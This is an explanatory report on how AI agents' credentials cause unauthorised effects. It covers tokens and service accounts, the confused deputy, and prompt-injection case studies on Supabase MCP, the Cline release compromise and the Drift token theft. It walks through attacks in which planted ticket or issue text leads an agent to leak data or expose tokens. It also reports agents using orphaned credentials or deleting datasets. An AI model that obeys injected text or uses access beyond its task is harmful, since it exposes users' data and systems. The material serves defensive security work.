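# Service identity misuse in AI systems: how an automated service's credentials can cause effects outside it

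## What is a service identity, and why does an AI application have one?

A service identity, also called a non-human identity by security specialists, identifies a piece of software, rather than a person, to computer systems. Organisations have used service identities for decades. A backup program that runs at three in the morning, for example, has to log in to the file store when nobody is there to type a password. AI applications need them for the same reason. A program built around a language model can read a private database or send a message only if it presents a credential, which is a password, key, certificate or token that proves its identity to the other system. Service identity misuse occurs when such a credential produces a result that nobody authorised, such as a customer's records being emailed to a stranger. The credential is often valid, which makes the misuse hard to tell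 from normal work.

An online shop might run a customer-support assistant. When a customer writes in about a late parcel, the assistant reads the ticket, looks up the order and emails a reply. To do this, it needs credentials for the ticket system, the order database and the mail service. It also needs an easily forgotten credential for the company that hosts the language model and bills the shop for each request.

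### Authentication, authorisation and the service account

When the assistant contacts the order database, the database has to settle who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what the request specifies (authorisation). The two can fail separately. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an internet standard for sending tokens with web requests, gave the failures different codes. An expired or invalid token produces error 401. A valid token with too few privileges produces error 403. (Confusingly, the official label of 401, the authentication failure, is "Unauthorized".)

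A service can prove its identity and still lack permission for what it requests. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on AI agents, which are AI systems that act through other software. They stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish whether that agent may take a given action for a given person as part of a given task.

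A service account represents a service identity in a particular system and holds the software's permissions there. In the typical version described in Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an administrator creates the account and grants it roles, which may allow as little as viewing the files in one storage bucket or as much as managing all the virtual machines in a project. The account has no password and cannot sign in through a browser because, according to Google Cloud, it exists for work that involves no end user.

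An application that authenticates as the account can reach everything the account can, even if its current task requires less. If the administrator attaches the account to a virtual machine, every application on that machine can authenticate as it, so a support assistant that shares a machine with a reporting tool may also have the tool's permissions. A user with the right role can also impersonate the account and get the same access.

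### The main kinds of credential

The mail service in the example issues a static API key, a string of characters that works until someone revokes it. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that has the key can use it. Such a key also tends to give access to the whole service rather than part of it. Developers choose it anyway because it is often the fastest way to get a prototype running.

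The support assistant uses an OAuth token for the ticket system. OAuth is a standard that lets the owner of some data give an application access to it without sharing a password. The owner approves the access, and an authorisation server then issues a token that represents access with a specific scope and duration. An application can also use its own credentials to get a token without involving an owner. The support assistant would get its token this way because it works for the shop as a whole rather than for any one customer.

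The assistant uses a cloud role credential to access the order database, which runs in the shop's cloud. The developers don't store a credential, because the cloud platform gives the program a short-lived one and renews it automatically. The program receives it because it runs on a machine with the right service account. Workload identity, which identifies a program by evidence of what it is and where it runs, builds on this idea. The alternative is a service account key, a private key that the developers download and the program uses to obtain tokens. Google Cloud says these keys are a security risk if they aren't managed carefully, and recommends alternatives whenever possible.

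A signed token carries its issuer's digital signature, so the receiving service can check it without contacting the issuer. The term describes how the issuer built the token, and an OAuth token or a cloud credential can also be a signed token.

Most of these credentials work for anyone who holds them, with no further proof of identity. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. An API key behaves the same way. Some newer schemes also require the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key, which NIST says can mitigate many cases of token theft.

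### What a token contains

Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, set out the standard fields of a signed access token. The support assistant's token for the ticket system might look like this:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | shop-login | The issuer, which made and signed the token |
| sub | support-assistant | The subject, whose access the token represents |
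| client_id | support-assistant | The application that requested the token |
| aud | ticket-system | The audience, the service for which the issuer meant the token |
| scope | tickets.read tickets.reply | The actions for which the token is valid |
| iat | 09:00 | The time of issue |
| exp | 10:00 | The time of expiry |
| jti | 7f3a91 | A unique identifier for this token |

The subject field here holds the assistant's name. If an employee had approved the access, the field would normally hold that employee's identifier, and the ticket system could identify which employee the assistant was working for.

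Before it acts on a request, the ticket system must check that the token comes from the expected issuer, names the ticket system as its audience, has not expired and has a genuine signature. The audience check prevents someone from using a token meant for one service to access another. The expiry check limits how long a stolen copy stays useful, though how much this helps depends on the lifetime the issuer chooses. The sample response in Jones and Hardt's standard contains a token that lasts an hour, while Bertocci's sample token lasts about 245 days, from April to December 2021.

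All of these checks rest on the signing key, the private key with which the issuer signs tokens. Anyone who holds it can make valid tokens with any subject, scope and expiry. Bertocci warns that a receiving service has to accept a signature from any of the keys that the issuer publishes, so an attacker needs only one signing key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft that followed incidents at major cloud providers, recommends limiting how far services trust each key and writing an explicit audience and scope into every token to contain the damage from a compromised key. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo adds that such a compromise makes attacks much harder to detect because the attacker can produce tokens that look legitimate.

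Even an intact token can permit more than a task requires. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the task or the limits on content. If the mail service applies no other restriction, an assistant given this scope to answer customers can send any text to any address.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, which are operations that ordinary software can carry out when the model requests them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". With the late parcel, it goes as follows:

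1. The shop's application sends the model the text of the ticket and a list of available tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes.
2. The model responds with a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number.
3. The application's code reads the request, queries the order database and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model responds with a second request, this time for the email tool, with an address and the text of a reply.
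5. The code sends the email and reports that it has done so. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting another tool.

The application's code uses the credentials only when it runs a tool. The sample request for a weather lookup in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* consists of an identifier, the tool's name, a city and a unit of temperature, with no key or token. The code that carries out the request supplies any credential the outside service requires, so the model can cause a credential to be used without seeing it. Keeping keys out of the model's input prevents the model from repeating them, but it doesn't limit what the model can cause the code to do with them.

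The separation is also less complete in practice than in the parcel example. Some agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer, including commands that read files. NIST observes that developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent with such a tool can come across them. Other tools, such as web search, can run on Anthropic's servers. When they do, the shop's application usually receives no record of the operation until it has finished, so the application cannot inspect the request first.

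Surapani and colleagues argue that developers should treat a model's request as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. In the basic loop, the code extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs the tool without checking whether the action is authorised. To add this check, a developer has to build a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect.

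### Disclosure and unauthorised writing

An external effect is a change or disclosure outside the AI application. A tool call can cause one directly, while a wrong answer on a screen does little until a person acts on it.

In a disclosure, data leaves the system. For example, the assistant might email one customer's order history to another customer. Unauthorised writing changes a record, code, a sum of money or part of the infrastructure. The assistant might close an unresolved ticket or, if its database role is broader than it needs, alter a delivery address.

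Writing and disclosure need different permissions. Changing something requires write access to it, while disclosing data requires only read access and some way to send the data out, a combination that Surapani and colleagues count among the six threats they consider. If a shop gives its assistant read-only access to orders, the assistant cannot alter them, but it can still disclose them if it can send email. Disclosure is also harder to undo, because the shop can restore an altered record from a backup but cannot recall an email that someone has read.

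### How an AI agent differs from a scheduled job

The shop probably sent automated email long before it had an assistant. Suppose a scheduled job runs every night, finds the orders that left the warehouse that day and sends each customer a notice. The job also has a service account, with read access to the same database and a key for the same mail service, so its formal permissions match the assistant's.

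The job's use of its credentials is easy to predict, because a reviewer can read its code and list every call it will make, in order. The recipient always comes from the order record and the wording from a template. The assistant's model chooses its calls one at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far, including a ticket that a stranger wrote. Surapani and colleagues draw the same contrast between a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against predefined resources, and an agent, which picks its tools as it goes and uses their results to decide what to do next. They add that an agent's reach can grow with no change to its code, when someone connects a new tool or a supplier changes the description of an old one.

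This upsets the usual way of setting permissions. Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, assumes that someone can specify those permissions in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put an open question to industry about how to apply the principle when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

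NIST describes many of the weaknesses in current agent deployments, such as shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access, as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right about the credentials themselves, since a static key in a configuration file is as dangerous when a scheduled job uses it as when an assistant does. The difference with an agent is that a model decides how to use the key while the program is running, so the agent's next call would still not be specified in advance even if an organisation fixed every old weakness.

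### Three routes to misuse

The assistant's credentials can come to do things that nobody authorised by three routes.

An attacker can misdirect the AI by writing a ticket containing text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The assistant then looks up or sends something that the attacker had no right to, without the attacker ever handling its credentials. A program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

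An attacker can also steal the credential itself, for instance from a log or a configuration file, and use it from elsewhere. The attacker can then act without involving the model, limited by the credential's scope, audience and expiry, and by how soon someone revokes it.

An AI can also overstep with no attacker involved. NIST warns that agents working from broad instructions may try several paths to a goal and use unexpected tools or data, with results as serious as deleting whole datasets. It adds that even under strict limits, an agent may find orphaned credentials, which are still valid although nobody manages them, and use them to gain further access.

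On any of these routes, the order database may receive much the same request, with a valid credential and sufficient scope. A theft may show up as a connection from an unfamiliar place. Misdirection and overstepping leave no such trace, because the request comes from the right program on the right machine. The database's log records the service account's name but not the reason for the call. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) listed "accountability gaps" among the risks when it announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies from four other countries.

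## How can text that an AI reads put its credentials to work?

A program that holds permissions and takes requests from people who lack them can end up using those permissions for the wrong person. Programmers ran into this problem decades before language models existed. The standard account concerns a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run.

### Hardy's compiler

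Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a Fortran compiler that Tymshare kept in a system directory named SYSX. The trouble developed as follows:

1. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features its customers used, so its programmers had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX, called (SYSX)STAT.
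2. To let the compiler write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records.
4. The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive optional debugging output. One customer had learned the name of the billing file and supplied it.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had the licence and agreed. The debugging output replaced the billing records, which were lost.

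Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a fault in each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could protect only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

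Hardy traced the failure to the licence, which gave the compiler a second source of authority. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until then. Afterwards, the compiler had its own right to write statistics in SYSX and the customer's right to write in the customer's files, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. This is why Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

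The compiler's request contained only a file name and an operation, and the operating system looked for any permission that would cover them. Security specialists call this ambient authority, because it applies to every request a program makes, even though the request doesn't identify the permission it relies on. An ordinary service account works in much the same way. When the online shop's support assistant queries the order database, the database checks what the assistant's account may do, but the query doesn't identify the customer or task it is for.

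Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and the computers also had permissions that did not concern files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer in the story could not have supplied a capability for the billing file because they never had one.

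### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, put the confused deputy into mathematical form. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(x) is the set of privileges that x has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
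2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

At Tymshare, o was writing and r was the billing file. All four conditions can hold even when no password is stolen, no token is forged, and every authentication check succeeds.

Read literally, the conditions also cover the compiler's harmless entry in the statistics file. The customer could not write to that file, but the compiler could, and running the compiler caused the entry. Gallo allows for such cases by letting Priv(U) include both operations the user may perform directly and those the user is entitled to cause. A customer of the shop can't query the order database but is entitled to cause a lookup of their own parcel. A service account's list of permissions does not record such entitlements, so the database cannot apply the first condition by itself.

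Gallo also proves that a system permits confused deputies if a program may use any permission it holds, regardless of which request led to the action. Binding a token to a cryptographic key can stop a thief from using the token, but it doesn't help here because the deputy is the token's rightful holder.

### What changes with a language model

At Tymshare, the customer's input had one defined use, naming an output file. A language model, by contrast, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of text. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation.

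In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the data from the command so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

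The attacker also no longer has to run the program. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes an email, a web page or a support ticket, and the application passes it to the model when someone else makes a request. In Gallo's definition, U is then whoever wrote that text, even if an employee with broad rights started the task. Checking the employee's rights would not reveal the problem.

This makes it hard to identify an attack from the action alone. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may be a clean-up that the user requested or sabotage that an outsider planted. The paper defines indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Applying this definition requires knowing which inputs led to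 the action. The paper's theory assumes an oracle, a function that supplies this knowledge, but a perfect version may not exist because a system would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network. By contrast, an investigator at Tymshare could have traced the file name back to the customer who supplied it.

Finally, the compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, whereas a model's compliance is a matter of probability. Siu and colleagues write an agent's next action as

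a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

An agent samples each action from a probability distribution that its model produces from the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's memory. A malicious ticket enters that record as the result of a tool call and changes the probability of each action. The same ticket may fail many times and then work, so a developer who sees the model ignore it once has little evidence that the model will always ignore it.

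### A disclosure: the Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could lead a developer's AI assistant to disclose a private table from a database provided by Supabase. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) summarised their scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The developer connects Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to tools and data.

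The database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each role may read or change. The security company Pomerium described three roles. Customers can create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff can read and answer tickets but cannot reach sensitive tables. The agent connects with a credential for service_role, which bypasses the row-level rules by design and can run any command on any table.

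The attacker files a ticket that contains instructions for the agent. Later, the developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the malicious one, retrieves the contents of a private table called integration_tokens and adds them to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read. Every step is within service_role's permissions, but even the shop's human support staff could not have opened that table. If the table holds what its name suggests, the attacker now has credentials for other services.

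Willison attributes the leak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind depend on a user having connected several tools that together supply the three elements, but in this case a single database connection supplied them all.

The case was a demonstration, though *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists it as an incident. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reported that no customer was known to have had a leak through MCP. Supabase accepted that the attack could work. It pointed out that MCP does not itself bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the connection in this case had higher privileges.

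Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the agent not to follow any commands inside the results. It had tested these warnings on less capable models and experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Restricting the credential has a more predictable effect. Willison notes that a read-only connection stops the agent from posting the stolen data in the ticket, because posting is a write to the database. Both he and Supabase still consider a read-only agent risky, and an email tool would give it another way to send the data out. Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the real records of a live service. A developer building a prototype can follow that advice, but the online shop can't, because its assistant needs the real order to answer a question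 about a late parcel.

*Systematization of Knowledge* observes that no normal support task involves reading the integration_tokens table, so someone monitoring the agent's queries could have noticed the attack.

### An unauthorised write: the Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job to the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The job had Anthropic's Claude analyse and respond to each new issue, which is a public bug report or request. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that hosted the job.

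The job's GitHub credential let it read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, GitHub also lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same material repeatedly. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from that cache and had access to the tokens for publishing Cline's software. An attacker who took control of the issue job could plant altered files in the cache, and the release job would then run them and expose its tokens. Like the compiler's permission to write anywhere in SYSX, the issue job's access to the cache came from where it ran and went well beyond what its task required.

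Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that tokens meant for publishing nightly test versions of Cline could also publish production versions. Two of the three registries from which developers install Cline tie a token to the publisher. The third, npm, ties tokens to a package, and Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line tool.

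Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate program, on the user's machine. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities.

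The immediate harm was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data, and the OSV entry lists the severity as low. Neither source includes the number of people who installed the altered version. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads, but the number of affected machines could be lower because an automated build may download the same package many times. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but it remained available for about eight hours.

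It is also uncertain whether prompt injection led to the theft of the token. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the real cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public. Khan calls the issue job the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the intruder used it. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't identify an issue that the intruder used to get it.

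If the intruder came in through the issue job, the case combines two of the routes to misuse. Injected text would have caused the agent to use its permissions in a way that exposed a separate credential, which the attacker could then use without any AI. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them.

### Choosing tools and authorising calls

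In both cases, somebody had decided which tools the agent could use, and the agent used only those tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this decision capability gating. ("Capability" here means a tool and is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities.) Per-call authorisation is a separate decision about whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. If the shop gives its assistant a refund tool, it has allowed refunds in general, but it would still need per-call authorisation to decide whether the assistant may refund a particular amount to a particular account.

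Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code for three widely available sets of software for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general-purpose frameworks, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether, after a model requests a tool call, the software by default checks the actual values in the call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

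LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all had capability gating, but none of them made the check. The first two find the tool the model named and run it with the model's values. They may use a schema to describe the form of those values, but an attacker's account number has the same form as anyone else's. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

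To show the gap in running software, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. A companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap. Mellafe Zuvic then repeated the LangChain test with ScopeGate, a policy enforcement point written for the study, placed between the model and the tools. ScopeGate refused the call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set, and all 29 from an attacking model that had 40 rounds to learn from its refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls.

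The audit covered a small sample of three frameworks, and its findings concern their default settings. Developers can add checks, and Stripe's remote servers may run some that don't appear in the public code. The ScopeGate results are weaker evidence because the same person designed the control and ran the tests. The audit doesn't depend on those results, and anyone can repeat it by reading the same code.

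It is less clear how much such a check would have helped Supabase's users or Cline. The agents in those two cases had tools that accepted any database query or command. An operator can easily list the accounts that may receive a payout, but would struggle to list in advance every acceptable query or command.

### Will better models ignore injected text?

There is good evidence that newer and larger models are better at disregarding instructions from strangers. Mellafe Zuvic also reported a test of 27 models in which the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, against 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. One flagship, a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did so. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study of models that write compliance documents, found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, compared with 55.8%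 for the much older GPT-4o and over 83% for three small open-weight models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

A model that resists attacks well on average can still be vulnerable to particular kinds. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, but attempts to make it falsify content succeeded every time. The wording of an attack matters too. Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injected request with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. The second wording raised the rate of unauthorised attempts from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from zero to 57% for a small model, Gemma 3 12B. A developer who tests only crude attacks may therefore think a model is much safer than it is.

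*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them leading models of late 2025. An attacker generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable, was also highly capable.

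These rates could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, and a real attacker would often lack these advantages. But the rates also count every failed experiment on the way to a success, which lowers them. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, is also the model that Cline's issue job used and that followed Khan's planted instruction every time. One well-chosen text can evidently work reliably even on a model with a low average rate across many people's attempts.

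An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, as a Gray Swan benchmark of Opus 4.5 shows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so some of the model's defences held up well against repetition, though most still failed by the hundredth attempt. The rates for ten and a hundred attempts are the relevant ones for a public ticket form, where trying again takes almost no effort.

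A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

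Progress in AI also helps attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared several models as attackers against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon itself was better than weaker models at rewording an injection so that the defending model would not recognize it as an attack. The paper suggests that a model's skill at prompt injection rises with its skill at other kinds of cyberattack. A model that resists attacks one year may therefore do worse the next, as attacking models improve.

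Comparisons over time also need care, because a lower rate in a later round of Gray Swan's competition could come from harder scenarios as well as from better models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran further rounds up to August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each one. The same report describes a public contest, sponsored by several AI developers, that offers large prizes for successful injections against agents in commercial use, so the developers evidently still expect people to find some.

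Better models make unauthorised calls rarer, but the harm a successful call can do depends on the agent's permissions. David C recommends judging the possible harm as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. The shop would have to consider what a stranger could do with its order database and email account.

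## What happens when an AI service's credentials are stolen, and how fast can they be cut off?

A thief who has copied an AI's credential can contact the other service directly, so the developer loses the several chances to intervene that they have when an attacker misdirects the AI. Someone with the support assistant's key for the mail service can email the shop's customers from their own computer, even while the assistant is offline. The assistant's instructions, the model's training against prompt injection and any checks in the application's code can't stop the thief, because the requests never pass through the model or the application.

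The remaining defenses are at the services that issue or accept the credential. The mail service can refuse the stolen credential or limit what any sender can do with it. A policy enforcement point helps only if the thief's requests must also pass through it to reach the mail service. Unless the issuer has bound the credential to a cryptographic key that the thief lacks, the harm depends on what the credential permits and how long it keeps working.

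### The tokens that Drift held

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records and support requests. When a business approved Drift's access, Salesforce issued Drift OAuth tokens for that business's records. Each token worked for only one business, but anyone who could copy all of Drift's tokens would have access to the records of every connected business.

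In August 2025, an attacker used these tokens to steal data from many companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, reports that the thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The advisory doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the tokens, but it rules out a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

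In the queries that Google published, the attacker counted the records in four Salesforce tables and retrieved up to 10,000 support cases and details of the 20 users who had logged in most recently. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. Support cases are likely to contain them because people sometimes paste a password or key into a request for technical help. With these credentials, the attacker could gain access to systems that had no connection to Drift.

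The attacker also had tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to Google Workspace, and used them on 9 August to read email. Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker got into "a very small number" of accounts and could have reached only accounts that their owners had specifically connected to Drift. Tokens from the same supplier let the attacker export thousands of records from one system but read only a few mailboxes in another, because customers' tokens differed in what they permitted.

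Nothing in Google's account suggests that Drift's language model was involved in the theft. The tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if Drift had been a simple contact form. But AI products tend to increase this kind of risk, because an agent becomes more useful as customers connect it to more systems, and its supplier then has more tokens to protect.

### How Salesloft, Salesforce and Google withdrew the tokens

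On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. By then the attacker had been using them for at least 12 days, and the last activity Google dated had happened two days earlier. Revoking the tokens was fairly simple because Salesforce had issued them all, so the two companies could cut off the attacker's access to every customer's records without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

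Finding out what else the attacker had took longer. Salesloft at first indicated that the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens on 28 August, 19 days after the attacker had used them. It revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. No single issuer could revoke all of those tokens, so each customer had to check its own list of connected applications.

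The credentials inside the stolen records were even harder to deal with, because revoking Drift's tokens did not disable an Amazon key that the attacker had already found in a support case. Google advised customers to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys, revoke any they found, and check whether anyone had used them. The Amazon keys Google described were long-term, so customers could not wait for them to expire. If the attacker copied such a key on 8 August and the customer revoked it on 26 August, the day Google published its advisory, the attacker had 18 days to use it.

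### Replacing a credential and revoking it

Google advised Drift's customers to "revoke and rotate" their credentials. Revoking a credential stops it from working, while rotating it gives the service a new one to use. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as a single task.

Suppose the shop learns that someone has copied its assistant's key for the mail service. Many services allow a customer to have several valid keys at once, so if the shop only installs a new key in the assistant, the thief can keep using the old one until the shop revokes it. The shop may not realise this, because email goes out as usual. If the shop revokes the old key before installing a new one, it stops the thief immediately but also stops the assistant from answering customers. An organisation that doesn't know which of its programs use a key may hesitate to revoke it for fear of breaking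 the others.

Revocation can easily go wrong. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked eight days later. The safest way to confirm a revocation is to try the old credential and see whether the service rejects it.

Replacing a key also doesn't, by itself, change what the key can do or where it is stored. If the shop's new key, like the old one, can send any message to any address and sits in the same configuration file, a thief who gets into that file again can misuse it in the same way.

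### How long a stolen credential keeps working

A stolen token works until it expires or the receiving service begins to refuse it, whichever comes sooner. If the thief copies it at time s, it expires at time e and the service begins to refuse it at time r, then the exposure time is

min(e, r) − s

The support assistant's token for the ticket system is valid from 09:00 to 10:00. Suppose a thief copies it at 09:10, and the shop notices and has the issuer revoke it at 09:35. If the ticket system checks with the issuer every time it receives a token, it refuses the stolen one from 09:35, and the exposure time is 25 minutes. But a ticket system that checks only the token's signature and fields can't detect the revocation, so it accepts the token until 10:00 and the exposure time is 50 minutes.

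The difference is much larger with a token that lasts 245 days, like the sample in Bertocci's standard. The exposure time is still 25 minutes if the ticket system checks with the issuer, but almost 245 days if it doesn't. A short lifetime therefore matters most when the receiving service doesn't check for revocation or when nobody notices the theft.

Short-lived tokens offer less protection when the application also has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens when old ones expire. If the thief also copies the assistant's refresh token at 09:10 and the shop revokes it at 14:00, the thief can get a last access token just before 14:00. A ticket system that doesn't check tokens with the issuer will accept it until almost 15:00. The exposure time is nearly 5 hours 50 minutes, even though no access token lasts longer than an hour. Drift's connection to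 Salesforce used both kinds of token, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both.

A service may also check a token once, then open a session in which it accepts further requests without checking the token again. If the session outlasts the token, the thief keeps access until the session ends. For this reason, Google recommended that Drift's customers set time limits on their Salesforce sessions.

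The calculation is different for a stolen signing key, such as the one taken from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Revoking individual tokens or waiting for them to expire achieves little, because the thief can make more. The key stays useful until every service that accepts the issuer's tokens has stopped trusting it. If n services trust the key and service i drops it at time dᵢ, the exposure time is

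max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) − s

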